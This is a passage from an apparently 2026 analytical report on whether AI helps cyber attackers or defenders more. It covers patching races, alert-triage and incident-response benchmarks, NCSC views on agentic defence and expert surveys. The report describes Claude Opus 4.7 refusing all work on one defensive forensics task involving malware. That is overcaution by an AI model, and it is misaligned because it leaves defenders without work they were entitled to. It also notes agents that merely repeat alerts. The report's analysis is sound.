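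Companies patch their own code faster than open-source projects do. Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while open-source projects had received 97 patches by the same date. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to the fact that a company can change its own code at once, whereas an open-source fix usually needs a volunteer and a formal disclosure process.

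Public records show the wider surge. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) notes that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 had passed 100,000 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 in its monthly update in July. The NCSC's chief executive said in early November that more than a thousand had been fixed the previous month in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, according to Martin.

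Such counts exaggerate the increase in danger. Most of the 442 Linux flaws published in one burst in July were low-severity, according to Risky Bulletin's *Linux kernel discloses 442 CVEs as AI bugpocalypse settles in*. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a lead maintainer, explained in *Surge in Linux Kernel CVEs* that the spike came partly from a review backlog that built up during weeks of conferences and holidays.

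### Release and installation

A patch helps users only after the maintainer has put it into a version they can install. Open-source developers usually correct the newest code first and then copy the fix into older versions that people still use, but sometimes nobody copies it. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi calls the result a backport gap and says that searching for such gaps used to be very hard and is now very easy. Because the fix is public, an attacker can learn from it what is wrong with the older versions people still run.

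Finders and maintainers often agree to keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready. Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents make these embargoes less effective because they can turn small public clues into a working exploit (InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026)). The BountyBench result on hints gives this argument some support, since even knowing the general type of weakness helped agents find more flaws. The result also suggests that a vague announcement is less safe than it used to be.

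Vendors have responded by releasing patches more often. Oracle has moved from quarterly to monthly security updates, and Adobe from monthly to twice-monthly. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, has moved to a two-week cycle, as Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports.

The National Academies point out that installing patches requires coordination between teams and has to avoid unintended consequences, so AI can't speed it up as easily as an attacker's search for flaws. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator within about a week, and press reports linked them to rushed patches. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had warned of this in August, in a letter quoted by Whitehouse.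 If a company tests every patch for two weeks to avoid shutting down its own systems, it remains exposed to attack during that time.

### A patching race

An illustrative calculation shows how much the timing matters. Suppose a patch comes out on day 0, and half of the systems that remain unpatched install it every 20 days. The share still exposed after *t* days, if *h* is the time it takes to halve the number of unpatched systems, is:

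share exposed = 0.5^(*t* ÷ *h*)

If attackers need 20 days to build an exploit, 50 per cent of systems are still exposed when the exploit appears. If AI lets them build it in one day, about 97 per cent are. The exposed share depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*, so defenders would have to patch 20 times faster to get back to 50 per cent. Each day, half of the systems still unpatched would have to install the patch.

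| Time for half of the remaining systems to patch | Exposed when an exploit appears on day 20 | Exposed when an exploit appears on day 1 | Average days exposed per system, exploit on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Almost none | 50% | 0.7 |
| 5 days | 6% | 87% | 6 |
| 10 days | 25% | 93% | 13 |
| 20 days | 50% | 97% | 28 |
| 326 days | 96% | Almost 100% | 470 |

Smaller improvements appear to help little in the day 1 column. Patching every 5 days instead of every 20 reduces the exposed share only from 97 to 87 per cent. The day 1 share is the right measure if attackers use the exploit against everyone at once, as an automated agent might.

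If attackers work through their victims over weeks, the number of days each system stays exposed matters more. In the original case, with an exploit on day 20, systems were exposed for an average of 14 days, counting those patched in time as zero. The early exploit raises the average to 28 days. To bring it back to 14, defenders need to cut the halving time only to about 11 days, which many organisations could achieve.

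The last row represents the hospitals that take an average of 471 days to install fixes, assuming they patch at a steady rate. AI hardly changes their exposure, because 96 per cent of their systems would be exposed even to an exploit that took 20 days to develop. Faster exploits do the most harm to organisations that patched quickly enough to avoid the slower ones. These hospitals would gain more from patching faster than from keeping AI away from attackers.

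The calculation assumes that attackers start work when users can install the patch. With a backport gap, they can start earlier. If a fix is visible for ten days before the release and attackers need one day, every system is exposed for nine days before its owner can install the patch. But a defender who finds a flaw first and keeps it secret until an automatic update has reached most users can protect those users before attackers learn of the flaw.

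### Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws?

If attackers and defenders find the same flaws, each one that defenders fix is one that attackers can no longer use. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, defenders fix 300 and attackers know 100. If each side finds flaws at random, attackers lose about 30 of their 100. If both sides use similar models that find the same flaws first, attackers might lose nearly all of them.

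Several cases suggest that different searchers find the same flaws. Stenberg's duplicate reports come from people running the same tools. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck describes one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. In all these cases, the searchers were defenders. The best-known overlap with attackers is from July 2025, when Google said that Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite that only attackers had known about. However, Big Sleep's search wasn't blind, because Google had clues from its own threat analysts.

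Older evidence, by contrast, suggests that defenders rarely found flaws that others had discovered and kept secret. RUSI cites RAND research in which zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery. At a constant rate, only about 13 per cent would have become useless each year, and discovery by defenders was just one possible cause. The research predates AI that can search for flaws at scale. Repeating it on exploits found since 2025 would show whether they now become useless sooner, but the people who hold such exploits have little reason to share them.

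### Does the supply of serious flaws run down?

So far, better models have kept finding more flaws. Mozilla fixed over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The number of flaws per Linux kernel release stayed around 500 for several years, then jumped to about 1,200 and now nearly 2,000, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release*. New releases also add code that brings new mistakes.

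But these numbers count the flaws people find, and we would expect them to rise in the first years of a better search even if the supply of flaws were limited. Results from curl suggest that heavily checked code may have few serious flaws left. Mythos reported five findings in curl, but only one was a vulnerability. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

The overlap between separate searches can be used to estimate how many flaws remain. If two teams independently find 100 flaws each in the same program and 20 are the same, each team has probably found about a fifth of the total, which would be around 500. If 80 are the same, the total would be only about 125. Frequent duplicates would therefore be good news, because they would mean that defenders are finding what attackers find and that few flaws are left. But the method only works if the searches are independent. Two teams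 using the same model will tend to miss the same flaws, so their findings may overlap almost completely even though next year's model will find more. The estimate would be more useful if it counted only serious flaws and came from running different models on unchanged code.

### Equipment that nobody can patch

Some machines will never get a patch because the manufacturer has stopped supporting them or has gone out of business. If these make up 10 per cent of all systems, at least 10 per cent will stay exposed in the race above, however fast everyone else patches. Discovery can then favour attackers permanently, because they can learn from a published fix about a flaw that will stay open in those machines.

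Shared components make this worse. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, and built an exploit that could forge a website's proof of identity. The maintainers have patched the library, but devices with the old version stay vulnerable until the manufacturer issues an update and somebody installs it.

Defenders can still limit the risk from unsupported technology. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that the NCSC advises organisations to replace such technology or bring it back into support, above all where it faces the internet. The agency has also been pressing operators to take industrial control systems off the internet. Attackers can't directly exploit flaws in a machine they can't reach, although those already inside the network may still reach it. Replacement is expensive, and a hospital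 scanner or factory controller can stay in service for decades, so the risk these machines add will depend more on budgets and network design than on who finds the flaws first.

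## How far does AI help with detection, response and recovery?

An organisation that can't fix every flaw has to catch the intruders who get in. In the CSF, this work belongs to three functions:

| Function | Work once an attacker is active | What AI does now | What tests have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Spotting suspicious events, sorting alerts, looking for intruders who set off no alert | Searches logs, closes or escalates alerts | Whether agents escalate the right alerts |
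| Respond | Working out what happened, containing the intruder, removing what they left behind | Reconstructs attacks, drafts clean-up plans, sometimes acts within preset limits | Quality of written plans, and actions in simulated networks |
| Recover | Restoring systems and data, checking that they are clean, resuming normal operations | Helps plan the restoration | Almost nothing |

AI may do little for defenders in detection, response or recovery because the model cannot do the work, the organisation does not trust it to act, or the organisation has not adopted it. A more capable model solves only the first problem.

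### Sorting alerts

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems. Its software records events such as logins, and detection rules turn suspicious events into alerts. In triage, a first-line analyst closes each alert or escalates it for deeper investigation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that large teams face tens of thousands of alerts a day, almost all of them harmless. Closing an alert about a real attack is a worse mistake than escalating a harmless one, because nobody may look at the closed alert again.

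Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH to test this first decision. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a company-style network, including a staged attack, through a working alert system. An agent got one alert at a time, chose what to search for in the surrounding records, and then dismissed or escalated the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack. Every agent in the table ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025. The counts are calculated from the rates in the paper.

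| How the agent worked | Attack alerts escalated, of 225 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, with up to three searches | 134 | 1 |
| Step by step, with each result guiding the next search | 109 | 15 |
| Majority vote of three step-by-step investigations | 103 | 3 |
| Review and revision of its own decision | 110 | 65 |
| Answers to its own checking questions | 67 | 69 |
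| AIDA, with a separate investigator, challenger and judge | 218 | 12 |

The first five agents often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong, though it may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. The step-by-step agent dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one did. The agent that reviewed and revised its own decisions corrected 16 errors but introduced 79.

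The team then designed AIDA to avoid these mistakes. One agent investigates and makes a decision, another challenges that decision without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a judge either makes the final decision or sends the case back for more searching. The judge also requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed only 7 attack alerts, or 3.1 per cent. The model was the same throughout, so the earlier misses came largely from how the agents organised their work.

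However, the test is easier than it looks. Two detection rules, both for web server errors, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A simple filter that escalated every alert from those two rules would have beaten AIDA, catching 220 attack alerts with no false alarms. Nobody would have known to write that filter in advance, but the sample can't be used to measure how well an agent copes when an attack and ordinary work set off the same rule, which is the hard part of triage. Tsegai and colleagues also designed AIDA after studying the failures on these same alerts. Only two of the attack alerts came from privilege escalation, and most of the rest came from scanning a website, so the results are weak evidence about catching an intruder who is already inside.

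Triage also misses activity that raises no alert, such as the AISI models' search of a copy of AISI's cloud platform. Looking for intruders who have raised no alert is called threat hunting. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes agents that help by connecting weak signals from different sources and keeping track of earlier findings, while an analyst leads the hunt. It is hard to measure how well these agents work because companies keep their networks private. *Open Security Benchmark* (2026) notes that no real company environment is publicly available for testing such agents from start to finish, and offers a frozen, curated one instead.

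### Why accurate detectors raise so many false alarms

As with cloned voices, even a very accurate detector can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because attacks are so rare. Suppose a company records 10 million events a day, 100 of them malicious. Its detector catches 99 per cent of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others:

true alarms = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

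Only about 1 per cent of the alarms are true. If a better detector cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.001 per cent, about 100 false alarms a day would remain and half of all alarms would be true. Raising the catch rate from 99 to 100 per cent would add only one true alarm a day.

An AI agent that sorts the first detector's alarms could have a similar effect. The last two columns below assume that the agents make errors at the same rates as on ALERT-BENCH, which is optimistic:

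| Per day | Original detector | Better detector | Original detector, then AIDA | Original detector, then the one-pass agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 99 | 99 | 96 | 59 |
| False alarms | 10,000 | 100 | 117 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 1% | 50% | 45% | 86% |
| Analysts' time, at 10 minutes per alarm | 1,683 hours | 33 hours | 36 hours | 12 hours |

With the original detector alone, the company would need about 210 analysts working eight-hour days just to look at every alarm, compared with four or five with AIDA. AIDA could therefore save a lot of time, but ALERT-BENCH didn't measure how much. A company could measure this by randomly assigning half of its alerts to analysts with AI and half to analysts without it, then comparing the hours spent and the attacks missed.

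The false alarms matter more if the system acts on them automatically, for example by cutting a computer off from the network. The original detector would wrongly disconnect computers 10,000 times a day, an average of twice per computer in a company with 5,000. About half of the better detector's disconnections would still be wrong.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the machine. Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop costs $50 in lost work, and wrongly isolating a payment server costs $100,000. With the better detector, each correct isolation comes with about one mistake, so to be worthwhile it has to prevent more than $50 of damage on a laptop or $100,000 on the server. With the original detector, it comes with about 100 mistakes, so the amounts rise to $5,000 and $10 million. An intrusion can easily cost more than $5,000, so automatically isolating laptops could be worthwhile even when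 99 per cent of the alarms are false, if each true alarm came from a separate intrusion. If all 99 true alarms came from one intruder, the company would lose $500,000 a day on wrongly isolated laptops to stop a single intrusion.

Which agent is better also depends on whether it advises an analyst or isolates machines. AIDA is the better adviser because it misses so little and an analyst can discard its false alarms. For isolating machines, the one-pass agent might be preferable, with about six correct isolations for each wrong one. It would miss 40 per cent of the attack alerts, but an intruder usually sets off more than one. If the misses were independent, an intruder who set off ten alerts would go undetected about once in 8,500 attempts. They probably aren't independent, because all five of the simpler agents missed the same 26 attack alerts. The one-pass agent's false-alarm rate is also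 uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm.

### Investigating and cleaning up

After detecting an attack, responders have to work out how the intruder got in, what they changed and how to remove them. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on this work. Researchers from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology broke into ten cloud machines using known weaknesses and saved a copy of each disk. For each machine, the agents received the disk copy, along with alerts and scan results from a security product, and had to write reports on the intrusion and a clean-up plan. Only 30 to 40 per cent of the attackers' actions could trigger an alert, so the agents had to search the disk to find the rest.

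Of the 23 models, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 79.0 per cent for detection and 65.7 per cent for planning. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7 and 36.0 per cent. No model found and dealt with everything on any of the ten machines. The agents were good at following up alerts but often missed changes that had not set off an alert. Their plans typically began with a correct step, such as stopping a malicious program, but left out others, such as replacing stolen passwords or checking that the company's service still worked.

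An incomplete clean-up can be nearly useless, because an intruder who has left three ways back in can still use the third if the defender removes only two. On average, the models scored 58.8 per cent for detecting these ways back in, known as persistence mechanisms, compared with 75.4 per cent for detecting malicious files, programs and network connections.

These are still large improvements on older tools. Opus 4.7 scored 67.8 per cent on persistence mechanisms, compared with 2.1 per cent for a conventional scan. This is one of the few comparisons that show what AI adds for a defender, but it may put the scanner at a disadvantage because the scoring also gives credit for evidence and explanation. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the models with human investigators, who are the more relevant baseline for a company that already employs some.

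The ranking is also less certain than it looks from the scores. Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at one of the ten machines, which was infected with self-spreading malware, so a safeguard meant to stop attackers blocked a defender. Its average covers only the other nine machines, and counting the refusal as zero would lower its detection score to about 71 per cent and move it out of first place. Three AI models, including Opus 4.7 itself, judged the reports, and averaging their scores reduces any bias but doesn't remove it.

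Other tests cover more cases. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tests 11 models on 25 in-depth investigations and 135 alerts, with tasks ranging from analysing malware to examining a computer's memory. *SIR-Bench* (2026) uses 794 cases based on 129 patterns from real incidents, and is designed to catch "alert parroting", in which an agent repeats the alert without finding anything new that an investigator could use. Such an agent could still score well on simple triage, because the alert is sometimes right.

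All these tests concern an incident that has already happened, so the intruder in SecRespond can't notice the investigation and delete files or move to another machine. No one carries out the agents' plans either, so a plan that would shut down a customer database loses points only if a judge spots the problem.

### Recovery has almost no evidence

There is almost no published evidence of how much AI helps with recovery. Recovery involves deciding what to restore first, finding backups that the intruder hasn't damaged, rebuilding systems and checking them before people use them again. In the ransomware example, it would include restoring the encrypted files and making sure the administrator's stolen credentials no longer worked.

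*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) comes closest to measuring how much AI helps with response and recovery. It describes an agent that tests its actions on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, before using them. The agent recovered from about 90 per cent of incidents in three attack scenarios, and its recovery actions took less than half as long as those of two other AI systems. But these times exclude planning, running the model and checking actions on the digital twin. If the actions take 5 minutes instead of 11 but the agent needs 20 minutes to choose and check them, the victim may recover no sooner. The paper also compares the agent's times with those of other AI systems, so the results don't show how much time an agent would save a human team.

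Speed can even be the wrong goal in recovery. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (2026) considers a factory whose login system an attacker has taken over. Restoring the newest backup first might bring the production software back quickly but leave the compromised credentials working. Restoring everything in the right order avoids this, though the backup itself may not be clean. The paper proposes a way to score recovery plans, but its example scores don't come from an experiment.

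The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes recovery agents that plan and make decisions instead of running a fixed script. To test whether these agents help, researchers could encrypt a copy of a company's network, have several teams restore it with and without AI, and then check whether the attacker could still get in. This would be expensive, but it wouldn't put a live system at risk.

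### Chismon's argument

Even a capable agent is of limited use if the organisation can't let it act. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, made this case on 21 September 2026 in NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. He starts from a maxim of the security researcher Halvar Flake, that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, sets out the rest of the argument:

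1. An attacker gets a clear sign of success, for example when an exploit works or malware makes contact with its controller. Automated tools do well with such signals.
2. A defender often gets no such sign, because there may be no clear point at which a defensive action has succeeded.
3. A failed attack may simply fail. A mistaken defensive action affects the live systems it is meant to protect, as when a patch takes down remote access or a firewall rule stops part of the business.
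4. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows defenders down.

Chismon concludes that defenders can't use AI in the way attackers can, and that AI-enabled attacks will probably grow as a result. Much of what holds defenders back is organisational rather than a lack of technical skill. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, lists some of the obstacles: getting money to replace an old server, finding a time to install patches, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it will break. A company can't remove any of these obstacles by buying an AI product.

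The calculation above supports the third step. With the original detector, an agent that isolated machines without approval would cause the kind of disruption an attacker wants. But the three steps don't apply equally in every case. Some defensive work has a clear test of success. For example, after closing a route into the network, defenders can check that they can no longer get in that way. Failed attacks can also set the attacker back by alerting the defender. And people don't have to approve every action as it happens. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* distinguishes traditional automation, which carries out actions that people approved beforehand, from agents that choose among several permitted responses. A company could allow an agent to isolate any laptop for up to an hour but require a person's approval to isolate a server.

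Chismon suggests starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for analysts, and judging the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. For example, making one employee log in again interrupts one person for about a minute. Changing a company-wide firewall rule may be just as easy to reverse, but it could stop thousands of people from working in the meantime. New Business reports that joint guidance from the NCSC and foreign partners also recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks at first.

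### What the NCSC and AISI expect AI to do for defenders

The NCSC also takes a more hopeful view of what AI could eventually do. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a joint post on how AI could bring "game-changing improvements" in hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating mitigation and response. It urges organisations to prepare now so that defenders keep an advantage as AI improves.

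Of the three areas, Chismon's objections apply most to automated response, because the agent changes systems that people are using. They apply less to the other two. In hardening, AI tools can scan continuously for flaws and configuration errors and work out how an attacker might combine them, according to a summary of the post in *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*. Much of this can happen on a copy of the system, and a second scan shows whether a fix worked. In detection and investigation, an agent can do most of the searching while a person makes the final decision.

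The joint post is about what AI could do for defenders, while Chismon's is mainly about what they can safely rely on it to do today, so the two don't contradict each other. Chismon says organisations should keep improving their security in the traditional way until agentic defence is ready.

### The UK's Cyber Shield

The British government wants AI to do much more than summarise threat reports. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a programme of the same name to build "agentic detection, analysis and response". The security minister, Dan Jarvis, outlined the idea in April 2026. In May, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said it should be operational within five years and would cover energy, water, healthcare, transport and finance, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*.

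The design pairs "red" agents, which probe systems for weaknesses, with "blue" agents, which defend them in real time. The Record reports that the organisations that own the systems would control the agents. This design could partly address Chismon's point about missing signs of success, because the red agent can test each change the blue agent makes by attacking again. Those attacks wouldn't show whether the change had also broken something else, such as the payroll system, unless someone had written a test for that.

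Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* lists six functions that the NCSC says the system will need:

- agents that are reliable and explainable enough to make safe changes in real time
- a secure way for agents in different organisations to cooperate
- automated discovery and mitigation of vulnerabilities
- sharing of what agents learn about threats across organisations
- automated scans of important British networks
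- rapid mitigation on a national scale, such as blocking known malicious domains

FutureScot reports that some of these still need research. Automatically blocking domains on a national scale is risky because one wrong entry could cut the whole country off from a legitimate service, even though a block is technically simple and easy to undo. CPO Magazine finds the plans vague so far, and the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, acknowledges "significant delivery challenges".

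### Capability, trust and adoption

The doubts about Cyber Shield involve all three of the possible causes of a gap:

- Capability: nobody has shown that agents can reliably do everything the plan requires. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that models from the first half of 2026 would miss some of an intruder's hiding places.
- Trust: Chismon says that making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is still an unsolved problem. In October 2026 the NCSC added a chapter on AI to its published list of research problems.
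- Adoption: Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that old infrastructure, slow patching and uneven experience with AI will keep most organisations from defending themselves at machine speed. He also questioned whether public bodies could sustain the cost.

Kevin Marriott of Immersive, another security company, asked whether anyone would fix the weaknesses that the agents find. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse said that the organisations he tests often have weak passwords, poorly enforced two-factor authentication and little visibility into their own systems. An agent could find missing two-factor authentication within seconds, but somebody would still have to approve adding it and deal with the complaints. Both critics work for companies that sell security services, but their criticisms fit the NCSC's own account of how attackers usually get in.

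Adoption is the least well measured of the three. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that 87 per cent of more than 1,500 security professionals are seeing more AI-driven threats and that few feel ready for them. Darktrace sells AI security products, so it benefits from concern about these threats. The figure also measures what respondents think about attacks, not how many of them use AI for defence or how many hours it saves.

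Researchers could separate the causes of delay by timing the same kind of incident under different conditions. Suppose an agent contains an intruder in 5 minutes on a copy of a company's network, where it can act freely, but takes 50 minutes on the live network, where a manager has to approve each step. A similar company without the agent takes two days. Most of the second company's delay comes from not having adopted the agent. A more capable model could save the first company at most 5 of its 50 minutes. The other 45 come from approvals, which the company could shorten by deciding in advance which actions the agent may take alone.

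## Why might the same AI help one side more than the other?

An attacker needs nobody's approval to let an AI agent act, so the same agent can save an attacker more time than it saves a company. Other differences between attack and defence favour defenders. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025), a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments from the security literature for an attackers' advantage and nine for a defenders' advantage. Lohn concluded that AI would strengthen some of these arguments and weaken others, so which side it helps more varies across the field.

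Potter and colleagues predict that AI will help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. They argue that many AI capabilities are useful to both sides, and that attackers are in a better position to use them.

### Tools that serve both sides

An equivalence class is a set of capabilities that serve attack and defence alike, so that improving one side's tool improves the other's. Potter and colleagues list nine defensive or general capabilities and give an attacking use for each. Three of the pairs are:

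| Defensive capability | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities | Find them in a target's systems |
| Detecting threats with machine learning | Develop better ways to evade detection |
| Configuring systems automatically | Install malware and gain access automatically |

In the first pair, attackers and defenders do the same task and get the same list of flaws. The tasks in the second pair match less closely. An attacker can keep changing malware until a detector misses it, but needs the detector or a good copy to practise on. The tasks in the third pair match even less closely, because a company's configuration agent starts with an administrator's permissions, which an attacker has to obtain first. Lohn likewise points out that keeping a hidden program running on a machine is a different task from finding and stopping it, so AI's effect has to be judged task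 by task.

Defenders also learn from attackers' tools, which often circulate in forums and public collections. Some defences, such as tested backups, are of no use to an attacker.

Equivalence classes alone can't show that attackers gain more, because a model that finds the same 100 flaws for both sides has given both the same help. Attackers gain more only if they can do more with the list than defenders can, so the prediction depends on how their jobs differ.

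### One success against many barriers

The best-known difference is that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to protect everything. If AI lets attackers make each attempt with little effort, they can keep trying until something works.

But as Hutchins and colleagues pointed out, one working defence can stop a whole intrusion. Lohn's two lists include both points. Both can be true because attackers need only one of their campaigns to succeed, but defenders can stop each campaign with a single working defence.

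Suppose an intrusion has eight steps, and the defender has a 20 per cent chance of catching the intruder at each. A single attempt succeeds about 17 per cent of the time (0.8⁸), and at least one of ten attempts succeeds 84 per cent of the time. If AI lets the attacker make 100 attempts, success is almost certain. The defender can offset this tenfold increase and bring the attacker's chance of success back down to 84 per cent by nearly doubling the chance of catching the intruder at each step, from 20 to 39 per cent.

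The defender's task is much harder if the attack has only one step. The defender would have to cut the attacker's success rate at that step from 17 per cent to less than 2 per cent. Lohn gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read other users' private information directly from web servers. The "one success" argument is strongest for services like these, which hold valuable data and are open to outsiders.

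The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. But a failed attempt can reveal the attacker's tools, which makes the next one easier to stop, or the defender may have a blind spot that the attacker can use in every attempt. Lohn imagines a defender whose AI has closed a million routes, facing a weaker attacker who knows only a thousand. If the defender has closed 99 per cent of all routes and the attacker's are a random sample of them, about ten of the thousand are still open, but none are open if the defender's AI finds every route that the attacker's finds.

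### Errors and delays

Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes. Potter and colleagues note that attackers can repeat a failed attack or try it on someone else, whereas a defender's mistake can disrupt the systems the defender is trying to protect. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights. AI models make errors that are hard to predict, so attackers can start using a new model while defenders are still testing it.

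Some attackers also need to avoid mistakes. A spy who wants to stay in a ministry's network for a year may lose access through one clumsy action, and a government that attacks another risks retaliation. Lohn expects such worries to make some attackers reluctant to hand decisions to AI.

This advantage should also shrink as models become more reliable. Suppose an agent performs an action correctly 90 per cent of the time. An attacker can already use it, and perfecting it would give the attacker only about a ninth more successes at that step. A hospital might not let the agent change its firewall until it succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, so the hospital would get no benefit until the agent reached that level, and then the full benefit. However, attackers would gain more than a ninth in long intrusions, where errors add up, and some hospitals would want a person to approve each change even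 at 99.9 per cent.

The last argument is that fixes spread slowly, which gives attackers time to look for unpatched machines. The National Academies see a similar problem in other defensive work that is hard to speed up, such as validating alerts and coordinating a response.

Lohn replies that slow defenders have more time to save. Attackers were already quick to turn EternalBlue, a leaked exploit, into the destructive WannaCry and NotPetya worms. But AI can save defenders that time only if it speeds up whatever is causing the delay:

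- If a team has too few people for a long list of updates, reliable agents could work through the list.
- If the team is worried about what an update might break, it needs an agent with expert knowledge of its systems.
- If the update is waiting for a signature, managers have to change the approval rules.

Even working much faster may not be enough for defenders. In the earlier patching example, they had to work 20 times faster to cancel out the attackers' gain.

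### What defenders have that attackers lack

Defenders control the network, so they decide which software runs, who can reach it and what the system records. They can also run as large a model as they can afford next to their data. An intruder has to run a model on the victim's computers or send data to one elsewhere, and either can raise an alarm. In Lohn's example, a defender can easily scan a gigabyte of the company's software for flaws, but an intruder risks detection by scanning it there or copying it out. This advantage doesn't extend to open-source software.

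Control also helps a company less if it doesn't know what systems it owns. Rob Joyce, when he led the US National Security Agency's hacking team, said his staff took the time to know a network better than the people who designed and secured it. AI could help defenders know their own networks by going through inventories and logs that are too large for a small team to read. Defenders can also give a model their own source code.

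As a group, defenders also have more money and data. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that security vendors can train better defensive models because they hold huge records of activity on clients' systems. It still predicts that attackers will have a window of opportunity first, because defenders are slow to adopt new tools. The money and data are unevenly spread, and a water utility with one IT employee has little of either. Lohn thinks expert-level AI could let small organisations like this protect themselves as well as large companies do, or better, because small organisations have fewer systems to attack. But if that AI is widely available, attackers will have it too.

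Finally, defenders can build software in which certain flaws are impossible. Memory-safe programming languages, for example, prevent most of the mistakes that let an attacker read or overwrite a program's memory. Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program has certain properties, but it has been too expensive for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took tens of person-years, according to Potter and colleagues.

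AI could make such proofs much easier to produce, and this is an unusually good use of AI for defenders. A computer can check each proof, which gives defenders a clear sign of success that much defensive work lacks, and a failed proof harms no live system. A successful proof is also of little use to attackers, because it shows that certain flaws are absent. However, a proof covers only the properties that somebody wrote down, and it doesn't stop an intruder with a stolen password. Replacing old software will also take years, so this is mainly a long-term advantage.

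### What a small group of experts expected

Potter and colleagues also asked experts which side AI would benefit more. They emailed a survey to colleagues who work on AI and security and asked them to pass it on. Of the 129 people who opened it, 34 completed it, and 35 answered this question. Respondents gave a score from 0 (only attackers benefit) to 100 (only defenders benefit), with 50 meaning both benefit equally.

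| Period | Mean score | Standard deviation | Margin of error on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next 2 years | 34.2 | 25.3 | ±9 |
| Next 5 years | 43.6 | 21.2 | ±7 |
| Next 10 years | 49.8 | 26.0 | ±9 |

The last column is a 95 per cent margin calculated from the other figures. It assumes a random sample, which this wasn't, since people often pass a survey to others who think as they do. Many respondents were also fairly new to cybersecurity. Of the 43 who stated their experience, 22 had three years or less.

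The survey is reasonable evidence that people in these researchers' circles expected attackers to gain more within two years. It also suggests they expected the gap to narrow. The mean rises by almost 16 points between the first and last periods. This exceeds the margin of error on the rise, which would be about 12 points even if each person's two answers were unrelated.

The ten-year mean of about 50 doesn't show that experts agree on parity. If half the respondents had answered 24 and the other half 76, the mean would be 50 and the standard deviation 26, almost exactly as in the table. Potter and colleagues' statement that the two-year balance favours attackers "by 31.7%" is also easy to misread. The figure is the distance between the mean and 50, divided by 50, not a forecast that attackers will gain 31.7% more.

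Ten respondents, about 29 per cent, expected defenders to gain more within two years. Because the sample is small, the share in a larger group of the same kind could be anywhere from 16 to 45 per cent. One of the ten argued that AI will make the easier part of security available to everyone, and that most attacks target that part. The NCSC's figures on attackers' usual entry methods support the second claim.

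The respondents who expected attackers to gain more mostly cited the "one success" argument. Others argued that attackers have stronger incentives because they profit directly from an intrusion, while defensive measures cost money and may disrupt other people's work. These reasons are more useful than the averages because they can be checked against what happens.

### Has the balance already shifted?

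Three organisations have given apparently different answers. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), published that September by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, judges that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, by letting them do more and respond to attacks in real time. It names three developments that could reverse this:

- The best AI could become so expensive to run that defenders can't afford to use it on all their systems, while attackers need to use it only on a few targets.
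- AI could automate the whole kill chain, which would make attacks much faster and easier to combine with military operations.
- AI could remain unreliable, which would hurt defenders more than attackers who don't care about collateral damage.

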